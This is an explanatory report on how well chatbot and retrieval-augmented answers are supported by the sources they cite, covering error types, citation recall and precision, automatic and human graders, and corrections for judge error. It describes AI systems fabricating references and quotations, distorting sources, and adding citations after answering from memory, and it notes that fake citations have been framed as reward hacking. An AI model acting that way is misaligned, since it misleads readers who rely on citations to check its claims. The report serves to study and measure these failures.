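# Whether chatbot answers match the sources they cite

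## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a source

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Many chatbots now search the web or a private collection of documents before they reply, and add citations to their answers, usually as links or bracketed numbers. Readers can use these citations to check an answer, but the cited source may not exist, or may support only a weaker claim than the one the chatbot made.

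An answer is *grounded* when the documents it draws on support its claims. A *claim* here is one checkable statement, and a single sentence often contains two or three. An answer can therefore be partly grounded, so researchers often check its claims one at a time.

### Answering from memory and answering from documents

A model asked for the capital of Germany will reply "Berlin" without consulting a document, because its training text contained that fact many times. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A plainer name is *model memory*. It works well for famous facts but badly for obscure ones, doesn't cover anything later than the training text, and includes no record of where each fact came from. A model relying only on memory can still produce text that looks like a citation. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search,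 commonly gave broken links and made-up titles and authors (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*).

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, searches a collection for passages that seem relevant and has the model answer from them. There is hardly any other way to answer a question about an unpublished letter in a record office, because the letter was never in the model's training text. A model that answers well from memory may not answer well from retrieved passages. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a public set of tests for factual accuracy, has separate scores for memory, search, grounding and questions that involve images.

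### How a document becomes a cited answer

For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system like those companies run and traced its wrong answers to the steps that caused them. Their cases show that many things have to go right for the system to answer correctly.

The system first splits every document into passages, because it searches and reads passages instead of whole files. A badly placed split can separate a passage from context that later steps need. In one case, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The explanation was in a passage about how "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where most typhoons form, but the country's name was in another passage. The search failed to connect the two, and the answer contained generalities about location, climate and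 topography. Archival material needs an even earlier step, in which optical character recognition (OCR) software turns page images into text. OCR misreads some letters, and the errors carry over into every later step.

The system then searches the passages. A small model has already converted each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model converts the question in the same way, and the system takes the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Similarity is a rough guide, and when Leung and colleagues asked one question about the fundraising of two companies, every top passage was about the same company.

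Another model then compares these candidates with the question, reorders them and passes on only the best few. In this case, the question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. The search had found the passage with Price's eight years, but this model ranked it below the cut-off, and the system answered that Torres's four years was the longer term. Even a high rank shows only that a passage is on the right subject. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) treats being on the subject and supporting a claim as separate things to measure.

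The surviving passages, the question and some instructions go into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave their models a typical instruction, which was to answer strictly from three passages and to reply that they were unable to answer if the passages did not contain the information. Irrelevant material in the prompt can still mislead the model. Leung and colleagues' system said that a company called Retail Emporium traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The documents did not name an exchange, but some unrelated passages mentioned New York.

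The model then writes its answer. Even with the right passage, it may ignore the passage, distort it, or claim more than it supports. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) adds that a passage may conflict with the model's memory or with another passage. Some failures at this step look like simple confusion. Asked what sentences two defendants received, the system reported four years for one and a right to appeal within 30 days for the other, whom the court had sentenced to five years.

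*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), points out that a standard RAG system does not produce citations unless its designers add a mechanism for them. Some designers instruct the model to add a marker after each statement as it writes. Others let the model finish and then look for documents that fit its sentences, so the cited document may have played no part in the answer. In the survey, 43 per cent of the studies cite whole documents, 40 per cent cite paragraphs and only 12 per cent cite single sentences. A citation to a whole 300-page volume is hard for a reader to check.

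It is hard to measure how many errors each of these steps causes. Leung and colleagues put 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine to their system, and a grading model marked 832 of the answers as wrong. Software then attributed about 30 per cent of the errors to splitting, 32 per cent to the search, 7 per cent to ranking and 33 per cent to the writing. Its choice of step matched that of human annotators only 58 per cent of the time, so these shares are rough, and they describe one system that nobody had tuned for the task. But fabrication accounted for just 34 of the 832 errors. Better splitting and more passages reduced the total to 534, with no change to the model that wrote the answers. Much of what a reader would call invention or carelessness by the model may begin before the model receives the passages.

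### Correctness, support and source use

A reader can ask whether a cited claim is true (*correctness*), whether the cited source supports it (*support*), and whether the model drew on that source in producing it (*source use*). Claims meet some of these criteria but not others more often than one might expect.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), a group at Google, set out the standard test of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement *s* "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the part of the source that the system points to. The evaluator chooses how confident the reader must be.

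A statement can be tested against a source only if it makes sense on its own and has a date attached. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested until someone uses the conversation to spell it out as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The date matters because whether "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is said.

An answer can pass this test without matching the source's wording. Rashkin and colleagues' source for Harrison's age at the album's release is a Wikipedia paragraph that does not state his age, but a reader can calculate it from the dates given for his birth (February 1943) and the release (November 1968). A harder case is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on a source that lists three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that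 these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. Readers have different background knowledge, so they can disagree in good faith about whether a source supports a claim, and no definition will entirely prevent this.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their measure and treated the source's reliability as something to measure separately. Some errors by Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, show why this was wise. They come from a New York Times article that the Miami Herald ran in 2026 as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that placed him first in a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google listed him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited the championship.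 The claim was false, but the source supported it. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the same product wrongly answered that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him.

A true claim with a citation that does not support it is the hardest combination to notice, and it seems to be common. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested AI Overviews for the newspaper in early 2026, when the feature ran on Google's Gemini 3 model. It rated 91 per cent of the answers correct, but only 39 per cent both correct and fully supported. Google objects that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble real searches. The errors would affect the 91 per cent figure more than the gap between the two figures. A bigger problem for the gap is that Oumi compared each answer with the fragments of text that the links pointed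 to, and the support may have been elsewhere on the page.

Unlike the other two, source use can't be determined from the answer alone. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other about Berlin's night-life. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document on the capital, it may have taken the answer from there. Or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation are the same in both cases. Post-rationalisation becomes visible only when the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

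Even when a claim is true and the cited source supports it, it matters whether the model actually used that source. A reader who opens every source arguably need not care, but one who opens a few, finds them sound and trusts the rest can be misled, because a model that answers from memory and then adds citations will do the same where its memory is wrong. There is some reason for worry. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that whether one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cited a document depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. A model may also draw on a document but garble it, so that the source it used does not support the claim.

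Research papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" for what this report calls support, and "citation faithfulness" for a citation that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" for support alone. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier distinguished *corroborative* attribution, which finds a source that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the training text that led the model to produce it.

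### Types of error, shown on one letter

A small example makes it easier to name what goes wrong. The letter below is fictional, as are the town, the people and the other documents in the example.

> Penmouth, 3 March 1887
>
> Dear James,
>
> The harbour wall gave way on Tuesday night and took two boats with it. Mr Pell is sure the builder used bad stone, though the surveyor has not reported yet. The Board may perhaps find money for repairs in April. I have lent Mrs Dunn four pounds until her husband gets work.
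>
> Your sister, Anne Corrie

If a chatbot wrote "The wall collapsed on 1 March 1887" and cited this letter, its answer would be grounded in the source. Corrie doesn't give that date, but 3 March 1887 was a Thursday, so a reader can work out that the Tuesday before was 1 March. The answers in the table are not grounded in the sources they cite. Each cites the letter unless the table gives a different source.

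| Type of error | What the chatbot writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | "The Harbour Board's minute book, HB/2/9, records the collapse." | No such minute book exists. |
| Unsupported claim | "Two fishermen drowned." | Corrie mentions lost boats and no deaths. |
| Distortion: lost qualifier | "The Board will pay for repairs in April." | Corrie wrote "may perhaps". |
| Distortion: reversed direction | "Corrie borrowed four pounds from Mrs Dunn." | Corrie was the lender. |
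| Distortion: opinion stated as fact | "The wall fell because the builder used bad stone." | This is Mr Pell's view, and the surveyor had yet to report. |
| Invented quotation | Corrie wrote that "the sea has ruined us all". | The words appear nowhere in the letter. |
| Source substitution | Asked for the surveyor's findings in 1887: "He blamed shifting sand", citing a report on a collapse in 1869. | The report is real and concerns a different collapse. |
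| Omission | Asked what the letter reveals about the cause: "Mr Pell blamed bad stone." | The answer leaves out that the surveyor had not reported. |
| Unsuitable source | "The collapse destroyed two boats", citing a holiday-cottage website. | The page agrees, but it is poor evidence for an event of 1887. |
| Confident answer where the record is silent | Asked whether the Board paid: "The Board refused." | No surviving document records the decision. |

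The "according to" test handles several of these. "According to the letter, the builder used bad stone" fails, and "According to the letter, Mr Pell was sure that the builder used bad stone" passes. But the test misses omissions. Every claim in the answer about Mr Pell is true and supported, so a checker who goes claim by claim will find nothing to mark, yet readers will still think the matter was more settled than it was. The holiday-cottage website also passes, because the test doesn't consider how good a source is.

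The checker also needs different materials for different errors. Anyone who has the letter can catch the distortions, the drowned fishermen and the invented quotation. Showing that the minute book is fabricated requires searching the catalogue and perhaps asking an archivist, since archives hold many items that their online catalogues do not list. Catching the source substitution may require someone who knows that the wall fell twice.

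The hardest case to handle well is a question that the sources do not answer. The system should then *abstain*, which means saying that it does not know or that the sources do not cover the point. Leung and colleagues' system had passages about a company's activities in 2018 but none about any fundraising that December. It answered that the company had raised no funds, treating a lack of evidence as proof that no fundraising had happened. Stronger models also had trouble abstaining at first. Joren and Zhang (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all now some generations old, did very well when the passages contained enough to answer the question, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they did not.

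### Where these categories come from

Researchers were sorting such errors before chatbots cited sources, and much of the early work concerned programs that summarise news articles. Rashkin and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Durmus, He and Diab in which people first judged whether a summary sentence made sense and then marked it "unfaithful" if the article did not express the information. This single label covered everything from a wrong name to an invented event.

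RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues released in January 2024, carried the exercise over to RAG and divided the errors by kind and by severity. A *conflict* contradicts the supplied text and *baseless information* goes beyond it, and each can be evident or subtle. Their examples show the range:

| RAGTruth category | Supplied text | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the injured travelled to Kathmandu by road. | A team airlifted them. |
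| Subtle conflict | The law bars trademarks that are "disparaging". | The law bars trademarks that are "disqualified". |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968. | They divorced and later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises the happy hour. | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

In the Penmouth letter's terms, most conflicts are distortions and most baseless information consists of unsupported claims. The trademark example is also a false quotation, because the altered word is inside quotation marks.

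The collection holds 17,790 answers from six models from 2023: versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news, and described restaurants and bars from a structured record. Annotators marked at least one error in 43 per cent of the answers, and information with no basis in the source was much more common than information that conflicted with it. The 43 per cent figure is not a useful guide to current models, but two decisions about what to count as an error are still relevant. Niu and colleagues counted a detail as an error if the supplied text did not contain it, even when it might well be true. Such possibly true details made up 13.5 per cent of everything the annotators marked. They also counted it as an error when a model read an empty field in a record as "no". This error accounted for 59 per cent of the marked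 passages in GPT-4's descriptions of businesses, and it is the same one as in the example of the company that supposedly raised no funds.

Later reviewers found that the original annotators had missed a great deal. Yu and colleagues report that when a second team rechecked 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for the whole test portion, using a model to flag doubtful cases and two people to decide them, and found 1.68 times more cases than the first annotators had. Error rates in this field therefore depend heavily on how closely annotators check the answers.

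More recent schemes mostly use variations of the same division. Yu and colleagues label each claim as entailed, contradicted or baseless. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) has four labels for sentences, "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" and "Supplementary", and treats the last as acceptable. These schemes all compare an answer with a fixed set of passages. They have no natural category for omissions, since an annotator cannot underline missing words, or for source substitution, where the answer may match its passages perfectly but the passages are the wrong ones. Leung and colleagues, who could see the whole collection and the expected answers, do have categories for incomplete answers and failures to abstain. They exclude faults in the collection, so their list doesn't cover real but unsuitable sources either.

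## How people and software decide whether a source supports a claim

Most published figures on unsupported claims come from the same four steps: splitting the answer into claims, pairing each claim with its citations, obtaining the text of the cited sources, and grading how well that text supports the claim. People did all of this in the first studies. Software now does much of it, and its mistakes can change the final percentage substantially.

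### From an answer to a list of grades

The simplest way to split an answer is into sentences. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) did this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, for which 34 people checked the citations of four search chatbots. They found no clear linguistic definition of a claim to use instead. They required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and excluded only such things as a chatbot's questions to the user.

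Some later studies have a language model split the answer into smaller claims. This can expose an error in half a sentence, but the splitting introduces errors of its own. Researchers have not settled how small a claim should be, and *Attributable by Construction* (2026) warns that rewriting a claim to stand alone can make it impossible to verify. For instance, Anne Corrie's letter from Penmouth mentions only "the Board". If the splitter expands this to "the Penmouth Harbour Board", a strict grader will not find that name in the letter. A splitter may also drop a claim, which then goes ungraded. Two law-trained annotators checked the claim grader in *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, but they worked from the claims its splitter had produced, so they could not have noticed any that were missing.

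Matching claims to citations is difficult because a marker after two statements may belong to both or only to the last. Obtaining the cited text is even harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a model with web search to judge whether references were real, but the model had no access to a database of court cases. It judged 57 per cent of legal references to be real, compared with 34 per cent of academic and 27 per cent of medical ones. It judged almost half of the legal references after a single search, and accepted 90 per cent of those as real. One search can confirm that a case with that name exists without confirming the volume and page. Some of the gap may exist because more of the legal references were real, but a grader that can't reach the source may well accept more fake ones.

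Liu and colleagues used the "according to" test to give each citation one of three grades. A citation gives *full support* if it backs everything in the statement, *partial support* if it backs some of it, and *no support* if it backs none. When a statement had several citations, the annotators also decided whether the sources together fully supported it.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turned these grades into two measures, which later studies have largely kept. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of an answer's citations that support the claim they are attached to. A chatbot that cited one fully supporting page and many irrelevant ones for every claim would have high recall and low precision.

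Suppose a chatbot uses Corrie's letter and a newspaper report to answer a question about the Penmouth harbour wall. The report, also fictional, mentions only that the surveyor inspected the wall on Monday 7 March 1887.

| Claim | Sources cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall fell on 1 March 1887. | Letter | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The surveyor inspected it six days later. | Letter, newspaper | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
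| Corrie lent Mrs Dunn four pounds. | Letter, newspaper | Yes, by the letter | 1 of 2 |
| The Board will pay for repairs in April. | Letter | No, Corrie wrote "may perhaps" | 0 of 1 |
| The harbour reopened in June. | None | No | None given |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60 per cent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 per cent. To get a single figure, researchers usually take the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67), or 63 per cent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a system can't make up for poor recall with excellent precision.

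The same answer can score differently under different rules. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation only if the sources together support the whole claim and no single source does so alone. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave half a point for partial support and, to save money, graded only the first citation of each sentence. If a grader decides that the letter partly supports the claim about repairs, the Penmouth answer scores 75 per cent for precision under the second set of rules instead of 67, while recall happens to stay at 60.

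Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures describe products from the first months of search chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest.

Good citations don't guarantee a useful answer. The more precise a system's citations were, the less helpful annotators found its answers (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four systems). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied text from the pages they cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which the cited pages supported but which didn't answer the question. In *Enabling Large Language Models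 to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested the extreme case, a system that returns the top search result word for word and cites it, and it got almost perfect citation scores.

### What the automatic graders do

Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each answer, so any large study has a strong reason to automate the grading.

The graders that need the least computation measure the *similarity* between a claim and its source. One version divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the total number of distinct words in both. Another converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A method called BERTScore does this word by word. But a source can resemble a claim without supporting it. "Corrie lent Mrs Dunn four pounds" and "Mrs Dunn lent Corrie four pounds" contain the same words, so they get the same word-overlap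 score against any source, even if the source supports only one of them.

An *entailment model* is trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first, if true, makes the second true as well. This is closer to deciding whether a source supports a claim. Gao and colleagues joined the passages cited by a sentence into one text, gave that text and the sentence to an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, and used its yes-or-no answer as the sentence's recall score. They also removed citations one at a time, and counted a citation as irrelevant if it could not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations still could.

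The entailment model matched human graders on 85 per cent of recall decisions and 78 per cent of precision decisions. It could not register partial support, so it gave lower precision scores. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the model scored highest, a method that also favours answers the model mistakenly scores too high. On one set of questions, the model put the recall of the chosen answers at 83.9 per cent, while human graders put it at 79.3 per cent. For answers produced without this selection, the two figures were within a percentage point of each other.

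A *model judge* is a general language model given written instructions for grading. Thakur and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a sentence, one cited passage and the definitions of the three grades, and advised it to try putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence. Model judges can handle paraphrase and some reasoning, but they too can grade a passage as supporting a sentence when the two only share a subject.

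*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest being GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, some of which had been altered to point to an unrelated case or to a different page of the same case. They caught at least 93 per cent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs, even though they were given the text of the wrong page. A few of these "wrong" pages may support the claim, since three legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84 to 88 per cent of the time, but that is too little disagreement to explain most of the misses. Telling the models to check the page itself raised the detection rate but also made them reject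 more good citations.

*Verbatim matching* requires no judgement. The chatbot must supply a quotation with each citation, and software searches the document for those exact words. Of the checks described here, only this one reliably catches invented quotations, but it has trouble with small copying errors. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) found that models often get a few words wrong, so its software looked for the passage that shared at least 70 per cent of its words with the quotation and replaced the quotation with the real text.

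Substituting the real text matters because a checker that accepted any quotation scoring above 70 per cent would let serious errors through. Corrie wrote that the Board "may perhaps find money for repairs in April". The false quotation "The Board will find money for repairs in April" would pass, because the two sentences share 8 of their 11 different words, or 73 per cent.

A genuine quotation may also be irrelevant to the claim. With the substitution in place, one small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 81 out of 100 for citing the right documents on a set of factual questions and 62 for quoting the right passage. On biomedical questions, it scored 49 and 24. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn about checking such quotations by their similarity to the claim. The model writes the claim and picks the quotation together, so the two will probably be similar whether or not the source supports the claim.

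### Whether a grader that works on one dataset works on another

Ding and colleagues tested whether it is safe to choose a grader because it did well in an earlier study. They ran eight automatic graders on 1,610 pairs of a statement and its cited evidence, which people had already labelled as supported or not. The pairs came from four datasets that researchers usually treat as examples of the same task. The graders were word overlap, two that convert texts to lists of numbers and compare them, a blend of both approaches, BERTScore, two entailment models, and MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims against documents.

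The measure was the chance that a grader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen supported statement than to a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the eight graders, plus a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that Ding and colleagues ran on a smaller sample.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Model judge |
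|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short factual claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search chatbots) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Of the eight graders Ding and colleagues compared, the entailment model was the best on short claims but barely better than chance on long explanations, where BERTScore did best. They counted a grader as transferable if it was statistically close to the best one on every dataset, and none of the eight was. On eight further datasets with 7,336 pairs, the entailment model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

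Ding and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but the length of the evidence may be part of it. The evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and a model trained on short pairs may struggle to combine many sentences. However, letting the entailment model read twice as much text did not help. The same model came out best, at 0.80, on another set of long answers whose evidence was short. The other entailment model did better on LFQA, scoring 0.72.

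They also simulated how a researcher would choose a grader, by picking the one with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, this grader scored 0.17 below the best available one. MiniCheck, used on every dataset, scored only 0.04 below the best, although nobody could have been sure of that without the labels. They advise having people label a sample of the material at hand and using those labels to choose the grader.

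The model judge never fell to the level of chance, but it cost about 100 times as much, gave no usable score for 15 per cent of the items, and was not the best grader on every dataset. The audit covers only English text. It also tests only single statements, so it doesn't show that a poorly chosen grader would rank whole chatbots in the wrong order.

### Good support from the wrong documents

Even a perfect grader would compare each claim only with the source the system cited, so the grader could give full marks to the earlier example of source substitution, about the wall that fell in 1869.

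Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured the problem for Qwen3-4B, a small model, running on a laptop. Each of the 63 tasks used a published paper's title and abstract as the research question. The model had to write a short report with citations, and the sources counted as correct were those the paper had cited, about 18 on average. All of them were among the 1,062 documents the system searched.

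Chaganti scored two things. *Faithfulness* is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, according to an entailment model. *Recall* here has a different meaning from citation recall. It is the share of the right sources that the report cites. Multiplying the two gives *trustworthy coverage*, which is high only if a system cites the right documents and represents them properly. In the best set-up with ordinary search, faithfulness was 0.581 and recall 0.396, and trustworthy coverage was about 0.22. (The product of these two averages is 0.23. The study's figure is slightly lower, presumably because it multiplies within each task before averaging.)

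When the model could read only the first 400 characters of each source, its faithfulness was 0.45 with sources it had found itself and 0.37 when Chaganti gave it the right ones. The system with worse sources therefore scored higher on faithfulness, which measures only support, but lower on trustworthy coverage, at 0.18 against 0.23. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, faithfulness rose to 0.58 in both cases. Recall with ordinary search stayed near 0.40 because the search had found only 43 per cent of the right papers, and the model already cited more than 90 per cent of those.

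Support scores also improve when a system deletes unsupported claims. When Chaganti added a filter that did this, faithfulness rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but recall fell from 0.39 to 0.27, so trustworthy coverage hardly changed. The faithfulness score also excludes sentences without citations, which made up more than half of the reports in the best set-up.

The absolute numbers deserve little weight. A paper's own reference list is only a proxy for the right sources, since other papers might have been equally suitable, and no person checked the entailment model's grades. The model estimated the probability that a source supported a claim, and 0.5 or higher counted as support. The faithfulness score of 0.58 rises to 0.67 with a cut-off of 0.3 and falls to 0.49 with a cut-off of 0.7.

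### How far human graders agree

Researchers check automatic graders against human judgements, but people do not always agree. In Liu and colleagues' study, three annotators graded each of 250 answers, and any two annotators agreed on more than 82 per cent of judgements.

A percentage like this can overstate how consistent the graders are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 citations as good. If each had picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 citations, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If the two people agree on 86 citations, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, values from about 0.4 to 0.6 are moderate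 and those from 0.6 to 0.8 are substantial. The kappa between Gao and colleagues' entailment model and human graders was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item belongs in the same category, because chance agreement is then so high that one or two disagreements can sharply lower the score. In Verma's study, three analysts all agreed on 80 per cent of a sample of just ten citations from legal briefs, yet a version of kappa for several graders came out at −0.07. Verma relied instead on a statistic that is less affected by lopsided data, which gave 0.85. Anyone interpreting a kappa therefore also needs the raw agreement and the share of items in each category.

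Thakur and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons between people and a model judge. They used answers from 45 systems that research groups entered in a 2024 competition run by the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-standing series of tests for search technology. When people graded 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage from scratch, their grades matched GPT-4o's 56 per cent of the time. GPT-4o found no support in 18 per cent of the pairs, compared with 35 per cent for people.

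On another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. The topics were different, but it seems likely that seeing the grade influenced people's judgements. An independent grader then regraded 537 of the disputed pairs, with a kappa of 0.27 with GPT-4o and only 0.07 with the original human graders. Both values are low, as expected for disputed cases, but the human grade is clearly not always right.

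One problem is that people tire of checking details. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries, each of which people had labelled as faithful or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But when five small model judges graded each sentence, the results suggested that people had often judged the summary's average quality and passed it if it was mostly sound. Depending on the collection, all five judges flagged 2 to 40 per cent of the summaries that people had passed. An annotator then reread 78 of the sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed an error in 61. Researchers who validate a grader against such labels may be rewarding leniency, which is a good reason to grade claim by claim.

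Models can agree closely with each other and still often disagree with people. On 160 of the statements in Ding and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels. Agreement with people varies a lot between tasks. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between a much smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, and the majority view of three people.

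Model judges also differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three of them with one annotator on about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 6 such claims and accepted 14 that the annotator rejected.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

These leanings distort any percentage that a judge produces, but if their size is known, simple arithmetic can remove the distortion. Suppose that a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on both good and bad citations, and flags 30 per cent of a chatbot's citations as bad. The flagged citations include 90 per cent of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones. To recover the true share of bad citations, subtract the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and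 the false-alarm rate:

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25

If a judge flags 30 per cent of citations as bad, but catches only 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones, the true rate of bad citations is 25 per cent. Of 1,000 citations, 250 are bad, and the judge flags 225 of them. It also flags 75 of the 750 good ones, for a total of 300. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for a judge's errors in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

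An imperfect judge overstates the rate of bad citations when they are rare and understates it when they are common. For a judge that is right about 90 per cent of both good and bad citations, the turning point is a true rate of 50 per cent. If only 2 per cent of a chatbot's citations were bad, this judge would flag 11.6 per cent, and most of the flags would be false alarms. As chatbots get better at citing, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the uncorrected figure.

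Errors by the model doing the checking can greatly distort the measured rate of bad citations. In Verma's test on citations to court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 per cent of those with wrong page numbers and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 4 per cent. If a fifth of the citations in a batch had wrong page numbers, GPT-4o would flag about 40 per cent of the batch and Claude Opus 4.6 about 11 per cent. Correcting for each model's error rates brings both figures back to 20 per cent.

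To use the correction, researchers estimate the judge's error rates by having people grade a sample that the judge has also graded. Relying on these estimates makes the corrected figure less certain, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for a margin of error that takes both samples into account. In one of their examples, the judge misgrades 10 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones, and about 200 human grades are enough to narrow the true rate to a range of ten percentage points.

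A weak judge's results are harder to correct. If the judge catches 60 per cent of bad citations and wrongly flags 40 per cent of good ones, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the result. The correction can't work if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge monitoring a company's transaction chatbots that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of error present and reported none in one set of conversations.

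A judge may spot one chatbot's mistakes more easily than another's, so comparisons between chatbots need particular care. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the gap between one judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. When Fiedler applied a judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models, a corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A study that ranks chatbots with a single judge therefore needs human grades for a sample of each chatbot's answers.

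## Checking cited references against catalogues and archive holdings

Every method of grading whether a source supports an answer requires the source's text. If the checker cannot find the text, they have to decide whether the source is hard to find or does not exist. A good librarian can usually settle this for a journal article, but may not be able to for a letter or a minute book.

### Testing a reference to a published work

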